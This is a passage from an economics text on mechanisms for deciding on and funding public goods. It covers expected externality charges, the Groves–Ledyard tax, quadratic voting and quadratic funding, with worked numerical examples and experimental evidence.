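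Reporting truthfully is best for Eli even if the density is not flat; a flat density is needed only to make the charge quadratic. Raising his report from *X* by one unit has some chance of changing the outcome. It adds *V* times that chance to his expected gain and *X* times that chance to his charge, so he stops at *X* = *V* whatever the chance is.

This is the expected externality mechanism, which Kenneth Arrow and, independently, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979. It solves the budget problem because each charge depends only on one person's report. In a group of 101, the group can collect Eli's charge of 10 and give each of the other 100 people 0.10. Nobody can raise their own refund by changing their report, and the payments always add up to zero.

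The expected externality mechanism balances the budget, but it makes truthful reporting best only on average, and only if the others are also truthful and everyone shares the beliefs used to set the charge. Game theorists call this a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. This is weaker than the property of a Groves mechanism, where truthful reporting is best whatever the others do.

### Large groups with evenly balanced opinion

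In Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, the charge becomes quadratic for a large electorate without anyone assuming a flat density. They consider 2*n* + 1 voters whose values for a proposal are independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, with standard deviation *σ*. By the central limit theorem, the total of the 2*n* other voters follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*√(2*n*), and the height of the curve at zero is

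*f* = 1/(2*σ*√(*nπ*))

Multiplying by *X*²/2 gives the charge:

*X*²/(4*σ*√(*nπ*))

Goeree and Zhang's own constant is twice as large because each of their voters gains *v* if they win and loses *v* if they lose, so 2*v* is at stake.

Suppose there are 10,001 voters and *σ* is $100. The others' total has a standard deviation of $10,000, and a bell curve that wide is nearly flat within a few hundred dollars of its centre. A report of $100 costs about 20 cents and a report of $200 about 80 cents. With four times as many voters, each voter would be half as likely to be pivotal, so both charges would halve.

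They propose using the quadratic charge for electorates of any size and refunding each voter the average of the others' payments. They prove that as the electorate grows, truthful reporting becomes an equilibrium and the group captures all of the possible gain over tossing a coin. Majority voting falls short of this even in the limit, capturing about 80 per cent of the gain if values follow a bell curve.

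People who care little about the outcome also gain. In the example, a voter with $200 at stake can expect to be $1.00 better off under this rule than under a coin toss, compared with 80 cents under majority voting. A voter with nothing at stake gains 20 cents from the refund. Only a voter with exactly $100 at stake, one standard deviation, does equally well under both rules.

On these figures, the right decision is worth about $4,000 more to the whole electorate than a coin toss, and majority voting achieves about $3,200 of that gain. A Clarke tax would always lead to the right decision, but it would collect a surplus of about $2,000 on average. If the group had to throw that money away, it would do better with an ordinary majority vote. Weyl points out that the surplus is of the same order as the gain when the average value is zero. He dismisses one proposed remedy, in which the group is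 split in two, one half's decision is picked at random and its taxes go to the other half. In a large, evenly balanced group this would capture only about 71 per cent of the gain, since the chosen half decides without the other. Bailey's refund does much better at this scale, so the budget can come very close to balancing even though Walker's theorem rules out a perfect balance.

### When one side is ahead

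Goeree and Zhang's result depends on the average value being zero. If the average is positive, the mean of the others' total grows in proportion to the electorate, while the total's standard deviation grows only with the square root. Suppose 10,001 voters gain $50 each on average from a proposal, with the same standard deviation of $100. The others' total then has a mean of $500,000, which is fifty standard deviations from a tie. The chance that one voter is pivotal is practically zero, so the expected harm is too, and a charge of 20 cents for a report of $100 would be far too high.

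Changing the constant would not fix the formula, because the density is no longer flat near a tie. If values follow a bell curve, the density $200 to the winning side of a tie is 2.7 times the density at the tie. An opponent who raises a report to $200 should therefore pay 2.7 times as much for the last dollar as a flat density implies, and a supporter about 0.4 times as much. These ratios stay the same however many people vote. Lalley and Weyl write that in this case the limit of the expected externality mechanism is "nothing like" quadratic.

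Goeree and Zhang (2012), in *Electoral Design*, reply that such a vote is hardly needed. If everyone knows that one option has the higher average value, the authorities can order it, and in a large electorate they lose nothing. Weyl objects that whoever makes that judgement becomes a dictator, since nobody can check it without asking the voters. His objection seems right for most public questions, where people disagree about which side has more to gain. An average of exactly zero is also a special case, though Goeree and Zhang have a point that groups tend to call referendums when the answer is unclear.

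### What the planner has to know

The authorities can calculate a Clarke tax from the reports alone, but to set an expected externality charge they need to know how likely each possible total is, and all voters must hold the same beliefs. Goeree and Zhang's formula reduces the information needed to the number of voters and the standard deviation, provided the average is zero.

Mistaken or differing beliefs distort the reports. Suppose the charge assumes a density of 1/2000, but Eli thinks close results are twice as likely. He expects each extra unit of his report to do him twice as much good as the charge allows for, so he reports 200 when the proposal is worth 100 to him. If Faye thinks close results are half as likely as the charge assumes, she reports 30 against when she would lose 60. The total is then 170 in favour instead of 40. If everyone misjudged the density by the same factor,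 all reports would stretch or shrink together and the same side would win.

Balanced budgets also do not make everyone willing to take part. Goeree and Zhang's voters choose between two new proposals and cannot opt out of the result. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when the alternative is the status quo and anyone may refuse to join, a large group's chance of adopting a proposal may shrink towards zero, even if everyone knows it would make the group better off. Goeree and Zhang answer that governments rarely ask for such consent, since people must pay taxes and homeowners must live with zoning changes whether or not they vote.

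## The Groves–Ledyard tax on departing from the average

A Clarke tax can balance the budget exactly only for a few kinds of preferences, and the authorities cannot set an expected externality charge without knowing how preferences are distributed. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, proposed a tax that always raises exactly what the public good costs and that the authorities can set without knowing what anyone wants. Their tax is less robust than a Groves mechanism because a person's best request usually depends on what the others request. The group gets the efficient amount only in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their request while the others keep theirs.

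### The rules

Each person names an amount to add to the public good, which may be negative, and the group provides the sum of the requests. Suppose that *n* people share the cost equally and that each unit costs *c*. Person *i*, who requests *r*ᵢ, pays

*cq*/*n* + (γ/2) × [((*n* − 1)/*n*)(*r*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ)² − *s*ᵢ²]

Here *q* is the total provided, *M*ᵢ is the mean of the others' requests, and *s*ᵢ² is their variance (the sum of their squared distances from *M*ᵢ, divided by *n* − 2). The authorities choose γ, a positive number that later writers call the punishment parameter. The squared term penalizes person *i* for departing from the others' average. The variance term is a refund that person *i* cannot influence.

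Total penalties equal total refunds for any set of requests, in or out of equilibrium. Before multiplying by γ/2, the penalties add up to *n* times the sample variance of all the requests. Each refund is the variance with one person left out, and the average of these *n* variances is the variance of the whole group, so the refunds add up to the same amount. This leaves only the cost shares, which cover the cost. The rule needs at least three people because, with two, each refund would be the variance of a single request, which is undefined.

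To see why the total is efficient, consider a person who asks for one more unit. It brings them their marginal benefit, MBᵢ, and costs them

*c*/*n* + γ((*n* − 1)/*n*)(*r*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ)

Each person does best to stop where their marginal benefit equals their marginal tax, and in a Nash equilibrium everyone has done so. Over the whole group, the cost shares sum to *c*. The departures from the others' means sum to zero, because the people above the average exceed it by as much in total as the rest fall short. The marginal benefits therefore sum to *c*, which is Samuelson's condition, whatever the value of γ. Groves and Ledyard's proof does not need quasilinear preferences.

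### The courtyard light again

Suppose the light costs 6 an hour to run, so each neighbour's share is 2. Light is at first worth 14 an hour to Dana, 8 to Eli and 5 to Faye, and these values fall by 1 with each hour. Subtracting the cost share leaves 12, 6 and 3, as before, so the best level is again 7 hours. If γ is 3, the neighbours request 4, 2 and 1 hours in equilibrium.

| Neighbour | Request | Others' mean | Cost share | Penalty | Refund | Total payment |
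|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 4 | 1.5 | 14 | 6.25 | 0.75 | 19.50 |
| Eli | 2 | 2.5 | 14 | 0.25 | 6.75 | 7.50 |
| Faye | 1 | 3 | 14 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 15.00 |

The payments add up to 42, the cost of 7 hours. Dana would end up 1.5 worse off if she asked for 5 hours instead of 4.

Without the penalty, each neighbour would pay 2 an hour. Dana would then want 12 hours, Eli 6 and Faye 3, and whenever one of them set the total to the level they wanted, another would want to change it. Groves and Ledyard note that the efficiency proof still holds when γ is zero, but an equilibrium hardly ever exists. The penalty changes the price of the last hour to 7 for Dana, 1 for Eli and −2 for Faye. At those prices, all three want 7 hours.

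### When the penalty equals the harm

The penalties and refunds in the table equal the Clarke taxes and refunds in the earlier example of this light because γ is 3. Groves and Ledyard show that a request amounts to a report of a quadratic value. With equal cost shares, someone who asks for *r*ᵢ reports a marginal value, after the cost share, that starts at γ*r*ᵢ and falls at the rate γ/*n*. When γ is 3 and there are three neighbours, this rate is the true one, 1, so by asking for 4 Dana reports her true starting value of 12. Her penalty then equals the harm she does to the others, and 4 is her best request whatever they ask for. In general, if everyone's marginal benefit falls at the same rate *b*, the Groves–Ledyard tax matches the Clarke tax with Groves and Loeb's refunds when γ equals *nb*.

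For other values of γ, the penalty does not equal the harm, but the light still stays on for 7 hours. If γ is 1, the neighbours request about 7.3, 1.3 and −1.7 hours. Apart from cost shares, Dana pays 16.5, Faye pays 3 and Eli receives 19.5, three times the amounts in the table. If γ is 30, they request 2.5, 2.3 and 2.2 hours, and the transfers are a tenth of those in the table. In every case, the marginal charge equals the marginal harm in equilibrium. Dana pays 5 beyond her cost share for the last hour, and that hour costs Eli and Faye a net 5 after their own shares.

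The square matters in this design because, with three or more people, the marginal penalties cancel for every pattern of requests only if they are proportional to the distance from the average, which requires a squared penalty. If the penalty rose with the fourth power of the distance, the marginal penalty would rise with the cube. One person far above the average would then outweigh several slightly below it, and the marginal penalties would no longer cancel.

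But rules of a different design need no quadratic charge. In a Nash equilibrium, each person correctly anticipates the others' requests, as neighbours might if they knew one another's preferences. The rule then only has to lead people to personal prices that add up to the cost and at which they all want the same amount. Lalley and Weyl's argument that the charge must be quadratic applies to voters who take the price of influence as given. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, describe a rule that Mark Walker published in 1981, in which each person's price per unit is an equal cost share plus the difference between two other people's requests. With people arranged in a circle, these differences cancel, so the prices add up to the cost.

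For the courtyard light, Walker's rule leads to requests of about 3.3 hours from Dana, −0.7 from Eli and 4.3 from Faye. Faye wants the least light but asks for the most, because under this rule a request also sets other people's prices. The prices are again 7, 1 and −2, but each neighbour now pays their price for each of the 7 hours. Dana pays 49, Eli pays 7 and Faye receives 14. Each is 24.5 better off than without a light. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed personal prices of this kind in 1919.

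### Losing out

Under the Groves–Ledyard tax, Faye pays 15 for a light worth 10.5 to her, so she would be better off with no light. The tax can even exceed a person's wealth. *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* (Groves and Ledyard, 1980) gives an example in which everyone except one person would spend all their wealth on the public good. That person pays a cost share and a penalty for asking for less. The others all make the same request, so the variance of their requests is zero and the person gets no refund. The total bill exceeds the person's wealth, and no equilibrium exists. Groves and Ledyard prove that an equilibrium does exist under otherwise standard assumptions if every efficient outcome leaves some minimum amount for private spending. The larger γ is, the smaller this minimum can be.

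### Too many equilibria

When preferences are quasilinear, there is only one equilibrium. *Counting Groves-Ledyard equilibria via degree theory* (Bergstrom, Simon and Titus, 1983) shows that many more equilibria appear when the value of private goods can depend on the public good. *On the Existence and Stability of Inefficient Boundary Equilibria* (Page and Tassier, 2008) gives the example of a beach house, which is worth more when the sea is clean.

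Suppose everyone is alike, but the members of a majority all make the same high request for clean water and the members of a minority all make the same low one. The minority's requests are further from the average of the others' requests, so its members pay net penalties, which go to the majority. The minority then has less to spend on beach houses, so clean water is worth less to its members and the low request is their best reply. If γ is small enough, there is an equilibrium of this kind for every possible majority. With three people there are three such equilibria, and with eleven there are 1,023, in addition to the one where everyone makes the same request.

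These lopsided equilibria still provide the efficient amount, but Page and Tassier prove that they are unstable, so a small disturbance drives people away from them. If there is a lowest permitted request, each has a stable counterpart in which the minority requests that minimum and the amount of the public good may be inefficient. The majority does better there than when everyone makes the same request, so it has a reason to push the group toward that equilibrium. Simulated participants in a companion study repeatedly ended up in these inefficient equilibria. A large enough γ eliminates both kinds of lopsided equilibrium, but the size required depends on preferences that the authorities do not know.

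### Reaching equilibrium in a large group

Even a single efficient equilibrium helps only if people can find it. Suppose that 30 neighbours have values that fall at the same rate as Dana's, that γ is 1, and that each person chooses a request assuming the others will repeat theirs from the previous round. If everyone asks for one minute too much, each will ask for about 14 minutes too little in the next round and more than three hours too much in the round after that, because each tries to correct the whole error alone.

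When people respond like this, the requests settle down only if γ is greater than about half of *nb*. With *b* equal to 1, the exact threshold is 0.75 for three neighbours, about 14.5 for 30 and about 150 for 300, so γ has to grow with the size of the group. Muench and Walker (1983), in *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?*, conclude that a very large economy may never reach the equilibrium, although the equilibrium exists and is efficient.

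Raising γ in proportion to *n* restores stability, but Arifovic and Ledyard (2012) explain in *Individual evolutionary learning with many agents* that a person in a large group then gains almost nothing by working out their best request instead of copying the others' average. If γ equals *nb*, Dana loses 9.4 by copying the average in the group of three, but would lose only 0.04 in a group of 300 with a hundred people like each neighbour. Someone who finds the calculation tedious might well skip it, and if everyone does, the requests no longer reflect what people want.

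### Chen and Plott's experiment

*The Groves-Ledyard mechanism* (Chen and Plott, 1996) tested the full tax on groups of five undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology. Each unit of the public good cost 5, and the best amount was 5 units. The five students had very different payoffs, and one lost money on every unit. In each round, they chose whole-number requests between −2 and 6, then saw the total and their own earnings. Four groups each played 25 paid rounds with γ at 1 and 25 with γ at 100. Two of the groups started with the lower value. Earlier experiments had mostly used simplified versions of the tax and paid participants only when the whole group agreed, so participants could make proposals they did not mean.

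| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount provided | 4.70 | 4.91 |
| Rounds with exactly 5 units | 28% | 47% |
| Requests equal to the equilibrium request | 38% | 80% |
| Group efficiency | 91.1% | 97.7% |

The stability condition that Arifovic and Ledyard cite would require a γ of at least 6.75 in this design, so the experiment compared a value well below this level with one far above it. The 91 per cent efficiency at the lower value masks a lot of variation. Penalties and refunds pass between members, so they cancel out in the group's total. The students also received fixed payments regardless of the amount provided, so a group that provided nothing would still have earned 115 out of a possible 225.

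The result for γ at 100 is also hard to interpret, because once a group had reached the equilibrium, copying one another would look the same as playing it. The equilibrium requests then lie between 0.98 and 1.02, so in whole numbers everybody should ask for 1. When γ was 1, they ran from −1 to 3, so the students had to work out different answers. Restricting requests to whole numbers also adds equilibria. If everyone else asks for 0, each student does best to ask for 0, and the same is true of 2, which gives totals of 0 and 10. Swarthout and Walker (2007), in *Discrete Implementation of the Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, found vastly more equilibria of this sort in the designs of two experiments on the tax, many of them far from efficient, and suggest that they may account for the results. In Chen and Plott's sessions with γ at 100, though, the total never strayed far from 5, which suggests that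 the students' payoffs did guide them at least at the start.

Chen and Plott do not recommend raising γ without limit. As γ grows, each person's best reply approaches the others' average request from the previous round, so the group's first requests determine where it ends up. They left open which value of γ is best.

### Later evidence on learning

Arifovic and Ledyard used a model of how people learn to look for a good value of γ. Each simulated player keeps a pool of 200 possible requests, occasionally tries a variation, and copies requests that would have earned more in the last round. In groups of five, the players reached the equilibrium at every γ tested, even at 1, where the usual theory does not guarantee it. They reached it fastest when γ was about 50, and more slowly when γ was very low or very high. Experiments with people showed the same pattern. In larger groups, the speed depended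 only on γ/*n*, so 100 players with γ at 1,000 took as long as five players with γ at 50.

This is encouraging for larger groups, but it does not resolve the worry about copying. The simulated players prefer the better of two requests however small the difference in payoff, but a person might ignore a small difference. The simulated players also play the same game repeatedly, as Chen and Plott's students did. A town that decides once on the size of a park has no earlier rounds to learn from.

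Van Essen and colleagues compared three rules that use Lindahl's personal prices, in groups of three over 40 rounds. Requests under Walker's rule never settled down, and the groups achieved less than half of the possible gain. Two later rules, by Kim and by Chen, also ask each person to predict the total and charge them for errors. Groups using these rules generally achieved between 70 and 95 per cent of the possible gain. Requests came closest to equilibrium under Chen's rule, but its strong incentives produced very large taxes and subsidies along the way. In the last ten rounds, its budget was out of balance by an average of 947 a round, while the most the group could gain from the public good was 243. The average imbalance under Kim's rule was 43, and the Groves–Ledyard budget would have balanced in every round.

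## Selling votes at the square of their number

The Groves–Ledyard tax may take a group several rounds to get right, and setting an expected externality charge requires estimating how likely each result is. Quadratic voting takes one round and uses the same price list for every question. On a yes-or-no proposal, each person buys as many votes as they like, for or against, and pays the square of that number in dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. People can also buy fractions of a vote, so half a vote costs 25 cents. The side with more votes wins.

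The organisers then hand the money back. In Lalley and Weyl's version, each person receives an equal share of what the others paid. On balance, person *i*, who casts *v*ᵢ votes in a group of *N*, pays

*v*ᵢ² − (sum of the others' squared votes)/(*N* − 1)

These amounts add up to zero, and nobody's purchase changes their own refund. Posner and Weyl instead split all the money collected equally. If a town of 1,000 people collects $10,000, everyone gets $10 back, so someone who spent $9 on three votes gains $1.

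### How many votes to buy

Let *u* be what winning is worth to a voter, and *p* the chance that one more vote changes the outcome. Another vote then brings an expected gain of *pu*, however many the voter already has. Its price keeps rising, though. The first whole vote costs 1, the second adds 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. For someone who buys in tiny fractions, the marginal price after *v* votes is exactly 2*v*. The voter stops where the marginal gain equals the marginal price:

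*pu* = 2*v*, so *v* = *pu*/2

Someone with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes and pays four times as much. If *p*, the chance that one more vote changes the outcome, is the same for everyone, each side's votes total *p*/2 times the value its voters have at stake, so the side with more at stake wins.

Posner and Weyl illustrate this with thirty people. Ten are like Anne, who would gain 1,600 from a project, ten are like Bruce, who would lose 800, and ten are like Carla, who would lose 400. Everyone thinks an extra vote has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the matter.

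| | Stake | Votes | Payment | Refund | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | +1,600 | 8 for | 64 | 28 | +1,564 |
| Bruce | −800 | 4 against | 16 | 28 | −788 |
| Carla | −400 | 2 against | 4 | 28 | −376 |

Each vote adds 16 to Anne's expected gain. Eight votes bring her 128 and cost 64, which leaves 64. Six or ten votes would leave her only 60. The project passes by 80 votes to 60, and the group gains 4,000. In an ordinary vote, it would fail by 20 to 10.

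The refund does little for Bruce and Carla, but it can more than make up a small loss. A person who would lose 20 from the project would buy a tenth of a vote for one cent, get 28 back and finish about 8 ahead.

### Other prices

At a flat price per vote, one person with a large stake can outvote a group of people who together would lose more. In another of Posner and Weyl's examples, votes cost $1 each and an extra vote again has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the outcome. A supporter who would gain $1,000 expects $10 from each vote and buys many, while an opponent who would lose $50 expects only 50 cents and buys none. If there are 21 such opponents, the project goes ahead although they would lose $1,050 in total. With the squared price, the supporter would buy 5 votes and each opponent a quarter of a vote, so the opponents would win by 5.25 to 5.

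Lalley and Weyl prove that only the square always gives the right answer under price-taking, which means that people act as if their own purchases do not change *p*. The economists Dennis Mueller and Charles Laine had used this assumption in the 1970s. In Lalley and Weyl's 2015 version of the model, the total influence available to all voters is limited, because a result can only be so uncertain. The value of *p* adjusts until the influence that people want to buy adds up to that supply. They consider every rule in which *v* votes cost a total of *c*(*v*), each extra vote costs more than the last, and the terms are the same for and against. The theorem is that the side with more value wins for every number of voters, every set of values and every supply of influence if and only if

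*c*(*v*) = *kv*², with *k* greater than zero

In one direction, the buying rule implies that at a price of *kv*² each person buys *pu*/(2*k*) votes, so the vote total has the same sign as the total value.

Conversely, if votes are not proportional to value, the side with less to gain can win. Some stake can then be multiplied by some factor without multiplying the votes by the same factor. Suppose a person with twice the stake buys more than twice the votes. If a large enough crowd with the smaller stake faces slightly fewer than half as many people with the double stake, the crowd has more to gain in total but casts fewer votes and loses. If a person with twice the stake instead buys fewer than twice the votes, slightly more than half as many people with the double stake can have more to gain in total and still lose to the crowd.

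Prices that follow other powers show how these errors arise. If *v* votes cost *v*ˣ, the marginal price is *xv*ˣ⁻¹, and the number of votes a person buys is proportional to

*u*^(1/(*x* − 1))

The table applies several powers to the vote in which three people would each gain 30 and a fourth would lose either 100 or 80. An efficient group rejects the proposal when the loss is 100 and adopts it when the loss is 80. The last column gives the largest loss that a hundred people, each gaining 1, could impose on one person by outvoting them.

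| Power of the price | Votes rise with | Loss of 100 | Loss of 80 | Largest loss a hundred people can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | a very high power of the stake | reject | reject (wrong) | 1 |
| 1.5 | the square of the stake | reject | reject (wrong) | 10 |
| 2 | the stake | reject | adopt | 100 |
| 3 | the square root of the stake | adopt (wrong) | adopt | 10,000 |
| Very high | hardly at all | adopt (wrong) | adopt | no limit |

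With a cubic price, the opponent who would lose 100 casts votes in proportion to √100, or 10, while the three supporters together cast 3 × √30, or about 16.4. If the price is instead the number of votes raised to the power of 1.5, the opponent who would lose 80 casts votes in proportion to 80², or 6,400, while the supporters together cast 3 × 30², or 2,700.

As votes are priced at ever higher powers of their number, the numbers people buy become equal and the result approaches majority rule. As the power falls towards 1, the person with the most intense preference decides alone. At a power of 1.1, votes rise with the tenth power of the stake, so one person with 80 at stake outvotes about 18,000 people with 30 each. Lalley and Weyl describe the square as the best point between dictatorship and majority rule.

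The theorem concerns which prices always produce the efficient decision, and it doesn't imply that a price close to the square does much worse. At a power of 2.1, seventeen people who would each gain 10 narrowly outvote nine who would each lose 20. That decision is inefficient, but the net loss is only 10, out of 350 at stake. A hundred people who would gain 1 each could impose a loss of up to about 158 on one person, compared with 100 under the square and 10,000 under the cube. The theorem also compares only rules in which a person's bill depends on their own votes alone. The Clarke tax depends on what other people report, and it leads to the efficient decision without a quadratic price.

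### Points for several goods at once

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in an unpublished working paper from around 1980 that a squared price is the only one that works for public goods that can be provided in any quantity. In their scheme, which Tideman and Plassmann describe, people pay in points instead of money.

The government proposes an amount of each good and gives every citizen the same number of points. Citizens spend points to raise or lower the amounts, and the change a citizen can request in each good is the square root of the points spent on it. With 100 points, a citizen might spend 64 on parks and 36 on libraries to request 8 more units of parks and 6 more of libraries.

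The 64–36 split is best for someone who values another unit of parks at 4 and another unit of libraries at 3. It gives them a total value of 4 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 50, while spending all the points on parks would give 40. The units they request are in the same ratio as their values, 4 to 3. If every unit took ten points, the same person would put everything on parks, because the 64–36 split would give only 36.4. Economists had noticed this flaw in earlier point-voting schemes, in which people almost always do best to spend all their points on a single issue.

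The government adds up the requests, changes the plan accordingly and asks again. Suppose one citizen asks for 8 more units of parks and 6 more of libraries, another for 8 fewer of parks and 6 more of libraries, and a third for 10 fewer of libraries. The requests for parks cancel, and the plan adds 2 units of libraries. The process stops when the requests for every good add up to zero.

At that point, each citizen faces the right relative prices. If one citizen asks for 8 more units of parks and 6 more of libraries, everyone else's requests must add up to 8 fewer units of parks and 6 fewer of libraries. Since requests are proportional to marginal values, the harm to others from slightly more parks and from slightly more libraries is in the ratio 8 to 6. The citizen's marginal prices, 16 points for parks and 12 for libraries, are in the same ratio.

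But this comparison measures harm in points. A person who values the next units at 400 and 300 requests 8 and 6, just like the person who values them at 4 and 3, because both have 100 points to spend. Tideman and Plassmann conclude that the outcome satisfies Samuelson's condition in points, and would satisfy it in dollars only if a point were worth the same money to everyone. They still find the scheme attractive when all goods are public, because wealth then has no influence on the result.

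It is less clear that a real group would reach the resting point. *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (Garg, Kamble and colleagues, 2017) studies a related procedure in which randomly chosen voters move a plan one after another, each within a smaller distance than the last. When the limit applies to the sum of the squared changes, and under one model of how voters respond, the average request is zero at any point where the process settles, just as it is at the resting point. Such a point exists under mild assumptions, and no other plan would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. But proofs that the process reaches such a point exist only for special kinds of preferences.

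Garg and colleagues also had more than 2,000 online workers adjust the US federal budget. With the squared limit, the process settled on several different budgets, and it consistently reached a single one only when the limit was a cap on the change to each item. Such a cap is the limiting case of pricing changes at ever higher powers. This version worked best in practice, but it ignores intensity, since people can change every item by the full amount no matter how little they care about it. If people's preferences about each item do not depend on the others, the result is the median of what voters want for each item.

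Lalley and Weyl's 2018 version of quadratic voting uses the same kind of currency for yes-or-no questions. Everyone receives a stock of voice credits to spend on many referendums, and someone who spends *c* credits on one casts √*c* votes. Spending a credit on one question means giving up its use on another. The buying rule holds only if there are enough questions, and each is small enough, that spending credits on one hardly changes what the remaining credits are worth.

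*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) also extends the rule to choices among more than two options. Each person supports or opposes every option as strongly as they like, and pays the square of each intensity to the rest of the group.

### Equal to the harm or only proportional

Pigou's rule requires a charge equal to the marginal harm, but a voter's price can be any multiple of *v*² because an electorate only chooses a side, while a polluter chooses how much to emit. A polluter who pays for only half the harm emits too much, just as Ben would overheat the office at half the price. If the price of votes falls by half and *p* stays the same, everyone buys twice as many votes and the same side wins. Hylland and Zeckhauser's resting point also stays the same, since requests that add up to zero still do so after everyone doubles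 them.

Everyone's votes do have to be the same multiple of what they have at stake. Posner and Weyl (2014), in *Quadratic Voting as Efficient Corporate Governance*, propose selling votes to shareholders and paying the proceeds to the company. A person with 40 per cent of the shares would then, in effect, recover 40 cents of every dollar they spent on votes, so they would buy two-thirds more votes than a small shareholder with the same amount at stake. With $60 at stake, they could outvote small shareholders with $90 at stake between them. Posner and Weyl therefore return to large shareholders only 1 per cent of their own payments.

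Although the charge need not equal the harm, it does so on average in a close vote. Suppose everyone else follows the buying rule, everyone's estimate of *p* is correct, and all narrow margins are about equally likely. A person who casts *v* votes changes the result only if the others' votes go the other way by less than *v*, which has a probability of *pv*. In those cases, the others' margin is *v*/2 on average. Each vote stands for 2/*p* of value, so the others lose *v*/*p* on average, and the expected harm is

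*pv* × *v*/*p* = *v*²

The person pays this price, which equals the expected externality charge, *fu*²/2. In the earlier example of 10,001 voters with evenly balanced values and a standard deviation of $100, a person with $100 at stake would owe a charge of about 20 cents. Under quadratic voting, the chance that an extra vote is decisive would settle at about 0.9 per cent, and the person would buy about 0.45 votes, again for 20 cents. If the organisers charged 4*v*² instead, people would buy half as many votes, each vote would be twice as likely to matter, and the bill would still be 20 cents. The organisers can therefore ignore the distribution of values, because the voters' own purchases adjust the price to it.

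So a voter's payment matches the harm they impose as an average across many possible results, but almost never in any one vote. A person with $100 at stake who decides the outcome may impose up to $100 of harm on the others and pays 20 cents, while thousands of people who changed nothing also pay. Even the average fails when one side is far ahead, because an extra vote then does practically no expected harm but the first one still costs a dollar. The side with the larger total stake still wins if everyone buys votes in proportion to their stake, because Lalley and Weyl's theorem requires only that people share one estimate of *p*, whether or not it is correct.

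### What the argument takes for granted

The calculation measures value in money or credits. The side willing to pay more in total wins, though it may not have more to gain in any other sense.

Everyone must also have the same estimate of *p*. If some people expect a closer result than others, they give their own stake too much weight, as they would under the expected externality charge.

People must also ignore any effect of their own purchases on *p*. Posner and Weyl's example with Anne, Bruce and Carla relies heavily on this assumption. The project passes by 80 votes to 60, so any one Anne could have bought nothing and still won. If Bruce knew what the others were buying, he could reverse the result by buying slightly more than 24 votes instead of 4. This would cost him about 576 and avoid a loss of 800. Posner and Weyl argue that the assumption is approximately right in a large electorate,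 where no one person can change the chance of a tie much. Lalley and Weyl write that it is unlikely to hold literally.

Quadratic voting also assumes that each person acts alone and under one name. A voter who acts alone counts only their own gain. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, calculates that *M* people who buy votes in their common interest buy *M* times as many votes per dollar at stake as they would separately. Squaring also makes it cheaper to spread votes over several names, since ten votes cost $100 under one name but $50 when split evenly between two.

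Finally, voters have to know what the outcome is worth to them and care only about its effect on themselves. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, point out that the main theoretical papers on quadratic voting mostly assume that everyone votes and calculates exactly how many votes to buy out of self-interest. Someone with $100 at stake in the electorate of 10,001 would have to work out that 0.45 votes is the right number, for an expected gain of about 20 cents after paying.

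## Matching private contributions by a square-root rule

Someone who gives money to a public good helps other people, as Bob would have helped Sally by paying for the radio station, so Pigou's reasoning calls for a subsidy here instead of a tax. Many sponsors already match private gifts. New York City, for example, adds six dollars to each dollar of small contributions to local election campaigns. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, object that sponsors choose such ratios arbitrarily, and propose a rule that sets the ratio for each gift. If *n* people give *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ to a project, it receives

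*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

In quadratic funding, a sponsor pays the difference between *F* and the gifts. Quadratic voting settles a given list of questions, whereas quadratic funding lets anyone propose a project and see who gives to it.

Suppose three neighbours, Gail, Hugh and Iris, give 1, 4 and 9 to a shared garden. The square roots are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, and the garden receives the square of that sum, 36. The neighbours pay 14 of this and the sponsor pays 22. If Iris gave the whole 14, the garden would receive 14 and the sponsor would pay nothing. The subsidy is the sum, over all pairs of contributors, of twice the product of their square roots, which is 4 for Gail and Hugh, 6 for Gail and Iris, and 12 for Hugh and Iris.

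### Where each contributor stops

Let *S* be the sum of the square roots, so that *F* = *S*². One more dollar from person *i* raises the project's funding by *S*/√*c*ᵢ dollars. For Gail this is 6, for Hugh 3 and for Iris 2. If *V*ᵢ(*F*) is what the project is worth to person *i*, they keep giving until the last dollar brings them one dollar of benefit:

*V*ᵢ′(*F*) × *S*/√*c*ᵢ = 1, so *V*ᵢ′(*F*) = √*c*ᵢ/*S*

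The fractions on the right add up to one because *S* is the sum of the roots. The contributors' marginal benefits therefore add up to one dollar, as Samuelson's condition requires, and the project gets the efficient amount.

Suppose the garden is worth 2√*F* to Gail, 4√*F* to Hugh and 6√*F* to Iris. Their best gifts are then 1, 4 and 9. The garden is worth 72 to them together and costs 36, a net gain of 36. Without the subsidy, only Iris would give anything. She would stop at 9, where another dollar of funding is worth one dollar to her, and the net gain would be 27.

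A contributor's influence is the amount they add to *S*, and their gift is the square of that amount, just as a voter's payment is the square of their votes. Each unit Iris adds to *S* is worth 6 to her, so by the voter's buying rule she adds 3 and pays 9. The price is also Pigouvian. When the garden has 36, another dollar of funding is worth 50 cents to Gail and Hugh combined. If the sponsor supplied that dollar, everyone except Iris would be 50 cents worse off in total, which is what Iris pays to raise the funding by a dollar.

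The marginal prices of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 are Lindahl's personal prices. If each neighbour paid their Lindahl price on every dollar of the $36 total, the bills would be $6, $12 and $18 and would cover the whole cost. Under quadratic funding, each person's price of raising the total starts at zero and reaches the Lindahl price only at the last dollar. Gail therefore pays a sixth of her Lindahl bill, Hugh a third and Iris half, and the sponsor must cover the remaining $22.

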